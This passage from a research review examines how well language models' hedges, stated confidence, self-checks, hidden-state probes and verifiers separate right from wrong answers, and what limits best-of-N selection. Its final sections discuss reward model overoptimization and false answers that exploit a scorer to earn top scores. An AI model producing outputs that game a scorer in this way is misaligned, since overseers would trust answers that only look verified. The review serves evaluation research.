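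### Hedging

Even without asking for a confidence score, users can see how an answer is worded. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether unprompted hedges such as "I think" or "might" mark the wrong answers. At the end of May 2026, the researchers asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in full and with the key reference removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

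About 75% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedges were rare, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Discarding every hedged answer would have cut the error rate from about 44% to 40%.

To answer one of the incomplete questions, a model has to guess who or what it is about. Yet wrong answers to these questions included a hedge only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete questions (27% against 22%), and the difference could be chance. Sadi and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so their AUROC may overstate or understate how well hedging would rank several answers to the same question.

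Asking a model to express its doubt in words is somewhat more informative. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to do this and converted their phrases to numbers using a table of 115 expressions rated by people. The numbers predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K. They often predicted it less well than scores based on token probabilities. The models also used words differently from people. For example, they wrote "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using the word would be. Fitting the numbers to each model's own record of right and wrong answers improved the predictions, but this requires labelled answers.

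### Training a model to check

Training can improve a model's judgement. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions, explain its reasoning and rate each solution from 0 to 10. The mathematics part of the training used 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 problems, and the reward was a logarithmic score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. At the start of training, the model rated nearly every solution highly. By the end, it could often tell when both solutions were wrong, including when they gave the same wrong answer, which a vote would count as agreement.

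Garg and colleagues then used the checker to decide when to stop sampling. It rated two solutions, and the model wrote more only if both seemed wrong. This was more accurate than majority voting with few samples and about as accurate with many, and it used fewer tokens. The same checker also worked on solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, where the method reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

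This is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to judge solutions of about the same quality as its own. The labels on the training solutions come from outside the model, but they concern other problems, so the checker must have learned a general skill at finding errors. It is less clear whether a similar skill exists for isolated facts, which have no steps to inspect.

A dialogue between models is another way to get a judgement without training. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to GPQA Diamond questions with three to five separate claims, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the weakest one. Haiku accepted the original answer on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct, about 30 points more than on the remaining questions. So a weaker model can help decide which answers to trust. Some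 of this gap probably reflects differences in question difficulty, because the method never had to rank rival answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, with weaker pairs of models, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers vanished or reversed.

### When self-judgement adds information

A model's judgement of its own answers adds information if true answers still score higher than false ones with the same probability and number of votes. P(True) met this test in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments, where it improved on counting votes alone. The self-checks that Mirzaei and Agrawal and colleagues tested lost accuracy, partly because the model's verdict overrode the vote. A verdict with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 is useful as a small weight or a tie-break, but using it as the final decision discards the vote, which was much stronger evidence.

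It also matters whether the model can see how often each answer appears among its samples. In Universal Self-Consistency, the model is given all its samples, duplicates included, and picks the most consistent one. Agrawal and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points compared with the plain vote, none clearly different from zero. Seeing the agreement seems to have prevented most of the loss in accuracy, without improving much on the vote.

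Most of the losses come from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may judge themselves better. But on Iwase and colleagues' four tests, GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was close to chance at separating right from wrong among its answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.57. The same model was excellent at judging smaller models' work on easier problems, which fits the 2022 finding that weaker models' answers were easier to judge. This suggests that how far the checker's ability exceeds the problem's difficulty matters more than the checker's size alone.

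For factual questions, self-judging should help most when a model has learned both a misconception and its correction. Kadavath and colleagues' results on *TruthfulQA* are weak evidence of this. Larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones when they saw the possible answers before choosing. But people had written those options and included a true one, which a model's own samples may not contain. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that their work does not separate the truth from what people say. If nearly everything a model has read repeats a misconception, its P(True) for that misconception will be high.

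A developer can find out which case applies with a few hundred labelled questions, by comparing the scores of true and false answers that have the same number of votes on the same question. If the scores don't differ, self-judgement adds nothing to the vote, even if it predicts well which questions the model will get right.

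## Scoring answers from the model's hidden states

A model's verdict on its own answer passes through the same final step that produced the answer. The hidden states that each layer computes before that step may hold information about truth that never reaches the output. If so, a scorer that reads them should find true answers that probability, voting and P(True) all miss.

The usual scorer of this kind is a linear probe. The model reads a question $x$ together with a candidate answer $y$, and the probe turns the resulting hidden state $h(x,y)$ into a score between 0 and 1:

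$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v \cdot h(x,y) + b)}}.$$

The researcher picks a layer and uses logistic regression to find the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ that best separate answers labelled correct from those labelled incorrect. Scoring a new candidate takes one pass through the model and generates no text.

P(True) has almost the same form as a probe. If we compare only the replies "True" and "False", it equals $1/(1+e^{-m})$ with $m = u \cdot h_L(x,y)$, where $h_L$ is the final layer's state and the model's own weights fix the direction $u$. A probe can also use earlier layers, and it learns its direction from labelled examples. The dispute over hidden states is about how much using earlier layers and learning the direction help.

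### Knowledge as correct ranking

Gekhman and colleagues turned the idea of latent knowledge into something measurable. Take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. A model's knowledge of the answer, relative to a scorer $S$, is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{incorrect})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

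At $K = 1$, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a scorer that uses its hidden states reaches a clearly higher average $K$ than any scorer limited to its output probabilities. Nobody can try every scorer of the second kind, so they compared a probe with three of them: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

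The experiments tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions each. The questions were about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. Each has a single answer that is hard to guess. For every question, each model produced a greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5-14B, marked each distinct answer against the reference. In a human check, 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the type of question.

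Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model's greedy answer got right, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at temperature 2. Half as many questions worked nearly as well. If they had just labeled the model's usual answers, the correct ones would have come mostly from questions the model can answer and the incorrect ones from questions it can't. The probe might then have learned only to detect questions the model can't answer.

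The labels are outside information, even though they did not include the facts being tested. The probe may also have learned more from them than how to recognize correct answers in general. One company can be the right answer to both a training question and a test question, so the probe could learn which companies are usually right. The probe also did better on questions about marriages, where it had little chance to learn this way because a spouse is rarely the answer to two questions.

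The hidden-state scorer had the highest average $K$ in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best output-based scorer's, but the advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best of the three output-based scorers every time.

One question for Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three scorers rated the candidate answers.

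| Candidate | Correct | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In this example, a majority vote and choosing the most probable answer both return "BMW". P(True) gives its top score to both a true answer and a false one. Gekhman and colleagues added "Volvo Buses" by hand because it never appeared in the 1,000 samples. "Volvo" did appear, and the probe would select it from the sampled answers because its score of 0.080, though low, is above the next highest, 0.065 for "BMW Group".

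### From ranking to selection

Gekhman and colleagues used each scorer to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Answer returned | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
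| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe beat the greedy answer by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable sample gained 1.1 points by finding probable answers that greedy decoding had missed. Using the hidden states added the other 1.4 points. For Gemma, the model with the largest gap in $K$, it added only 0.5.

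A large gap in $K$ can come with a small gain in accuracy because $K$ counts every correctly ordered pair, while selection depends only on the top candidate. If a question has 100 false candidates and the true answer outranks 95 of them, $K$ is 0.95 but the selected answer is still false. The questions about marriages averaged more than 200 distinct false candidates each.

The published comparison also leaves out selection by P(True), which ranked answers better than the other output-based scorers. Selecting by P(True) may therefore achieve some of the 1.4 points without access to hidden states.

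On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every false answer on 9% of all questions, even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no sample be correct in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%. With so many false candidates per question, the true answer would rarely rank first by chance.

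This is the strongest evidence in the study that hidden states contain facts the model doesn't express. It doesn't help with reweighting samples, because the 32.0% in the table required someone to supply the true answer.

### Knowledge lost at a threshold

A probe's success is evidence for reading the hidden states only if the output lacks the same information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point at which the information disappears. They asked Qwen models to answer YES or NO to whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as swapping two of the things mentioned.

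The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures that weren't in the probe's training data. Taken alone, these results look like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

But the model's output also contained most of the signal. For each question, Villuri and colleagues computed the margin $m$, the score the model gave to YES minus the score it gave to NO. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. However, it was positive for all 1,200 questions, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Since the model answers YES whenever $m > 0$, it answered YES to every question, whether or not the conclusion was valid.

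Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on labeled questions with other logical structures. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, largely preserved the questions' ranking by margin, and raised accuracy to 81.4%.

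| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's written replies were less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model's because 113 of the larger model's replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as model size increased.

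Like poor calibration, a shifted threshold doesn't change the order of the candidates' scores. It can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because $K$ depends only on that order. On the Volvo question, P(True) was above 0.9 for four of the six candidates, which looks like a shifted threshold, but it was also higher for "BMW" than for "Volvo", which changing the threshold can't correct.

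The general lesson is to compare a probe with the ranking that the model's output already provides, because a probe that beats the model's written reply may only be correcting a threshold. By that comparison, the hidden states added little in the logic task, while their contribution in the factual task ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt is also quite different from recalling a fact, such as who married whom. The probe's advantage varied even among artificial tasks. Villuri and colleagues asked the smallest model to check where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.581 for the probe and 0.538 for the margin. Hidden states may therefore add most when the model has worked out part of an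 answer but little of it reaches the output.

### Weak baselines and surface clues

The choice of baseline also matters for a result in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simpler method than a trained probe. For each of fifty labelled questions, the method subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the correct one. It averages these differences to get a direction, then scores a new candidate answer by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

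Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, scoring answers by a direction in the hidden states beat choosing the option with the most probable text by up to 32 points on science and general knowledge tests. On TruthfulQA, the direction picked the right option 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for text probability. But text probability is a weak baseline, because it also depends on an answer's wording and length. These gains don't show how much the direction would improve on a better score computed from the model's output, such as P(True).

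The large gain on TruthfulQA could mean that the models' hidden states represent misconceptions as false even when the models tend to output those misconceptions. It could also come from a difference in style, because people wrote the test's answer options and the true ones may tend to be more cautious or to deny what the question assumes. A direction fitted on fifty TruthfulQA questions could detect that difference. A direction fitted on science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to models representing different kinds of correctness separately, but a direction that relied on a clue specific to one test would also fail to transfer.

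Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier using only such clues often predicted correctness better than a probe. It relied on ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC on new logical structures was 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. The models' mistakes were often sentence fragments, which can be spotted without hidden states. The names in the test by Gekhman and colleagues offer fewer such clues.

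Statements that people or templates produce can also be easier to classify than a model's own mistakes. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built more realistic sets of true and false statements for two open models, including some based on the models' own answers. Their results only partly supported earlier findings that hidden states encode truth, and generalising to the model-generated statements remained difficult. This difficulty matters for selection because the model writes every candidate.

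### Recalling something is not the same as being right

Even with good baselines, a probe may respond to something that usually accompanies truth rather than to truth itself. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, regardless of whether it recalls the right answer.

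They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted the wrong completions by how they arose. They blocked the model's attention to the subject of each statement and measured how much the output changed. If the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to something the model had learned about the subject. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often appears near his name. If the output changed less, they treated the error as closer to a guess, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of someone the model has learned nothing about. LLaMA made 1,406 errors of the first kind and 7,381 of the second.

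The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers with LLaMA-3-8B.

| Scorer | Errors of association | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

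Probes easily detected guesses, but so did a count of Wikipedia page views, which uses no information from the model. The probes were much weaker at detecting errors of association, which resemble the misconceptions that voting and sharpening reinforce. These errors made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about, and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

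Errors of association resemble correct answers partly because the sorting selected errors that depended heavily on the subject. But these errors also behaved like correct answers when Cheang and colleagues disturbed other parts of the computation, which the sorting had not used.

The result is limited evidence against using a probe to select answers, because each answer in the test belongs to a different question. The AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a probe would rank "Honolulu" above "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. For errors of association, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 while the answer's probability was at chance, so the hidden states contained some information that the probability lacked.

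If probes mostly detect obscure or difficult questions, another model's hidden states should work equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states computed from the question alone. Some probes used that model's own hidden states and others used a different model's.

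Over whole tests, a model's own hidden states did not reliably predict its success better than the other model's states did. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that predicted one model's success largely predicted the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that only one model answered correctly. On those questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's in all three factual tests. In a version that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage averaged about 0.02 in AUROC across layers. They found no advantage in mathematics.

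The disagreement questions favour a model's own states by design. If another model's hidden states show that it will answer one of these questions correctly, the model under test must have failed, so accurate information about the other model makes the prediction worse. The advantage is still evidence that hidden states reflect what each model has learned, and it makes sense that this would appear in recall before calculation. It is weak evidence of how much a probe would improve the choice between answers, because these probes were never given an answer.

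### Why a model misses an answer it can recognise

The model never produced some true answers in 1,000 samples, even though it could rank the right name above 200 wrong ones. Several studies from 2026 trace this failure to the first token.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the true answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy, and so did a plausible wrong one in the models tested with one.

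The first token of the true answer is outside information, and it can narrow the possibilities greatly. If the answer is a physicist and the model is given the token "Ein", it can finish the name with little knowledge of the question. To distinguish this effect from recognition of the correct answer, Sok and colleagues compared the correct start with an incorrect one that led to the same type of answer and was equally probable beforehand. Models continued the correct start more confidently, even when it had not been among their own top candidates, which is evidence of recognition. But searching over possible first characters without using the true answer gained little, because the models still favored their own wrong starts.

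Supplying the correct first token fixed about two thirds of the errors where the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but under a third of those where it had ranked below the thousandth. Drawing more samples can produce correct answers in the first group, though a scorer would still have to prefer them. In the second group, sampling will hardly ever produce the correct first token.

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with single words. They gave six open models definitions and asked them to name the words. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When shown four options, it chose "unilateralism" in every order, and when told that the word began with "u", it gave the correct word in all 20 samples.

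The models failed all 21 attempts on 15% to 29% of the English words. They could still pick most of these words from four options. Twenty more samples recovered the word in only 11% of failures. Giving the models the correct first letter raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points over such a retry, while giving them a wrong letter lowered it below the retry's rate.

These figures overstate how many words the models had stored but could not retrieve. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well, models chose the wrong word 28% to 41% of the time, so some correct choices must come from matching the options to the definition. Models given a first letter could also have searched for words that fit both the letter and the meaning, and the researchers' controls could not rule this out. The models' stated confidence did not distinguish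 failed from successful naming, but signals computed from inside the models did.

In other cases the true answer is probable, but greedy decoding misses it because its probability is split across several wordings. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probability of every first token that could begin an accepted form of the true answer. For one question, "Saint Basil's Cathedral" could start with "Saint" (0.24), "St" (0.12) or "C" (0.13), together about half of the total probability, but the greedy answer began with "Mos" (0.31). A majority vote that treats different wordings as one answer could recover the true answer.

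In nine instruction-tuned models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers had at least 0.2 probability on first tokens of the true answer, and the share rose with model size. These figures overstate latent knowledge, because about 80% of these answers began with one of those tokens and then went wrong, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine from the start. Without such cases, the share falls to between 3% and 10% of wrong answers.

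Merging different wordings would help with only some of those. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, the wrong first token was on average about 1.5 times as probable as all the correct ones combined. Almost all the correct probability had also concentrated on one wording, so merging would add little. Base models of the same size did not become as confident in their wrong first tokens, so Yeom and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning. This fits the loss of calibration other researchers have measured after such training.

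### How much selection can recover

We can use the results of Gekhman and colleagues to roughly group their questions by what kept the model from answering correctly. The figures are averages over the three models.

| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The probe selected a correct answer | 23.7% |
| The samples included a correct answer, but the probe chose a false one | 20.6% |
| No sample was correct, but the probe would have ranked the true answer first | about 7% |
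| No sample was correct, and the probe would not have ranked the true answer first | about 49% |

A better scorer could get some of the second group right. How many depends on why the model produced the correct samples. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some were lucky guesses, which is plausible when a model names 200 different spouses for one person. In those cases, the hidden states would not distinguish the correct name, and identifying it would require outside information. The probe was also simple, trained on a single layer, and all three models were small, so the gain of 1.4 points over the most probable sample is a result for this set-up, not a general limit.

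No scorer can help with the third group, because the right answer has to be among the samples before a scorer can pick it. Having the model reason before it answers may put the right answer there. Sok and colleagues found that models reached the right answer through their own sampled reasoning, without help from the true answer, on most of the errors that the first token had corrected. But reasoning changes the distribution the answers are sampled from, so the gain would not be due to reweighting alone.

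## How sample count and verifier errors limit selection

If the right answer is missing from the samples, the obvious remedy is to draw more of them. When one random sample is right with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ samples is right with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For a single question with $p = 0.02$, coverage is 18% for ten samples and 87% for a hundred. But a verifier still has to pick out the right sample, and drawing more samples does not improve the verifier.

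Coverage over a whole test grows more slowly because questions differ in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model has limited benefit because Llama and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same problems. Their success rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80.

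With enough samples, Llama's coverage of MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, reaches 98%, while majority-vote accuracy stays near 43%. Factual questions show a similar gap. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), going from 16 to 32 samples raised a Qwen model's coverage on TriviaQA from 86.0% to 87.9%. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 77.1%, and accuracy with a probe on the hidden states stayed at 77.8%. On SimpleQA, 32 samples covered 24.6% of the questions, but both selection methods were right on less than 8%.

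### Coverage from guessing

A model can have high coverage without being able to solve the problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a person who had never seen the problems could reach full coverage with 1,000 guesses on each.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) built a baseline that gives the same list of answers for every test problem: the $k$ most common answers in the benchmark's training set. They compared it with up to 1,000 samples from each of twelve models on 128 MATH problems.

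The list alone covered 73% of the problems at $k = 1000$. All eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, covered less than the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97%, but ten of its samples followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%. Most of the model's gain over the list therefore came from its first ten samples.

These results cast doubt on an earlier finding that Pythia-160M, which solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, solves 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions with correct final answers from the much larger Pythia-12B and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the model derived $10 = 4x$, concluded that $x = 5$, and so reached the right answer.

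On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, the list came from training questions of the same type, so it used some information about each question. With enough guesses, it covered more questions than samples from Gemma 2 and Gemini models. The comparison somewhat favours the list, because its entries are all different while a model's samples often repeat.

A scorer based on the model alone cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Coverage figures, such as the 44% in Gekhman and colleagues' test, may therefore overstate what selection could achieve without outside information.

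### The ceiling set by a verifier's errors

Suppose a verifier passes a correct answer with probability $t$ and a false one with probability $f$. The user draws $N$ samples and returns one that passes, choosing at random if several do. A sample is correct and passes with probability $pt$, and it is false and passes with probability $(1-p)f$. An answer that passes is therefore correct with probability

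$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. More samples only make it likelier that something passes. Writing $s = pt + (1-p)f$ for the chance that one sample passes, Iyengar gives the probability that the whole procedure returns a correct answer as

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The table uses $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a verifier that is right about 90% of the answers it sees.

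| One random sample is right | Selected from 10 samples | Selected from unlimited samples | Coverage of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | 66% | 69% | 100% |
| 10% | 43% | 50% | 100% |
| 2% | 11% | 16% | 87% |

Selection is weakest on the questions that the model gets right least often. If a verifier is nine times as likely to pass a correct sample as a false one, and a fraction $p = 0.1$ of the samples are correct, there are nine false samples for every correct one, so half of the answers that pass are false. At $p = 0.02$, about 84% are false.

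Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $t/f$, which is the likelihood ratio that Agrawal and colleagues measured for self-checks. Here the ratio is 9. For 90% of passing answers to be correct at $p = 0.02$, with $t$ still at 0.9, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.2%.

Passing false answers therefore does more damage than rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a language-model judge that passed 33.6% of false answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of false answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On a question with $p = 0.1$, these rates imply ceilings of 22% for the judge and 77% for the reward model. The reward model would need an average of about 13 samples to pass one, compared with about 3 for the judge, but a user can draw more samples.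 The reward model may do worse in practice, because its figures come from false answers made by corrupting correct ones, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Taking a majority vote of several judges doesn't lower $f$ when the same false answers fool most of them. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight judges. Suppose each judge passes any correct answer 90% of the time, a third of the false answers 70% of the time, and the other false answers never. At $p = 0.5$, 79% of the answers that one judge passes are correct. A majority vote of very many judges passes all the correct answers but also all of that third of the false answers, so the figure drops to 75%. Extra judges lower the ceiling if they multiply the pass rate for false answers by a larger factor than the pass rate for correct ones. Iyengar's judges did this on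 MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

### Answers that pass late

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for computer programs. As the verifier, they used the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of programming tasks. They then ran much larger sets of hidden tests to find out which passing programs were actually correct.

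Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the hidden ones. For some of these models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single sample from GPT-4o, so drawing more samples could not raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted them all to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

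The share of false passes also rose with the number of attempts, even though every sample came from the same distribution. The easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard ones. For the verifier with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, if $p$ is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.02 on the other half, an answer that passes on the first draw is correct 76% of the time. If nothing passes until the tenth draw, the question is almost certainly a hard one, and the answer is correct only 17% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same trend when human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had passed.

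Sampling until an answer passes the verifier can therefore raise accuracy while making the system less truthful, because false answers replace abstentions. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1, no program as 0 and a faulty program as a negative number. When a faulty program scored −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they describe, even with no penalty for computation.

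### The top score picks out the scorer's errors

When a scorer gives a number instead of a verdict, we can work out how far best-of-N moves the distribution. Let $u$ be the share of the model's samples that score no higher than the returned answer. For one random sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is

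$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 3.86 for $N = 128$, assuming no two samples tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. This happens with the goldfish question if the scorer ranks "months" first. Best-of-N can then at most return "months" every time, so the divergence levels off at $\log(1/0.3) = 1.2$ nats.

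The divergence grows slowly with $N$, but the selection becomes very narrow. At $N = 100$, half of the returned answers come from the top-scoring 0.7% of samples. The result therefore depends on the scorer's accuracy on those samples, which may be quite different from its average accuracy.

For example, suppose 30% of a model's samples are true. The scorer ranks every true answer above every false one, except that 1% of all samples are deceptive: false answers with some feature that earns them the highest scores. This scorer puts 98.6% of true–false pairs in the right order. Best-of-N returns a true answer if the N samples include at least one true answer and no deceptive ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.69^N$. This probability is 30% for one sample, 88% for ten, 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for five hundred.

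*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, is the standard study of this effect. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and selected responses with the imitations. The stand-in's rating first rose and then fell as selection got harder. For best-of-N, it followed the curve

$$\alpha\sqrt{d} - \beta d,$$

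where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. This is the same form as Choi and colleagues' approximation for gentle selection, with a negative second term. Larger language models gained less from selection, but the gap between the imitation's score and the stand-in's was about the same. The stand-in rated general quality, so the curve doesn't measure truth directly.

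More samples can improve accuracy if the scorer is good enough. Iyengar shows that as $N$ grows, accuracy on a question approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores, so continued sampling helps when that share is close to 1. Huang and colleagues show that if the scorer always ranks the correct answer first, $2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta$ samples are enough to return it with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the correct answer leads by $\Delta = 0.02$, about 300 samples are enough for a 95% chance of success, while their bound for voting gives 15,000.

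### When best-of-N is the best choice

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how to balance the benefit of more samples against the harm. For true quality between 0 and 1, they compare best-of-N with some better procedure and show that its shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's own samples, and $C$ measures how far the better procedure departs from the model. If the better procedure always returns a true answer, $C$ is $1/p$. As $N$ grows, the left-hand term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, but the right-hand term rises because they are also more likely to include a badly scored one. In the example with 1% deceptive answers, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.01 if the scores are otherwise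 accurate. The right-hand term then reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at $N = 100$.

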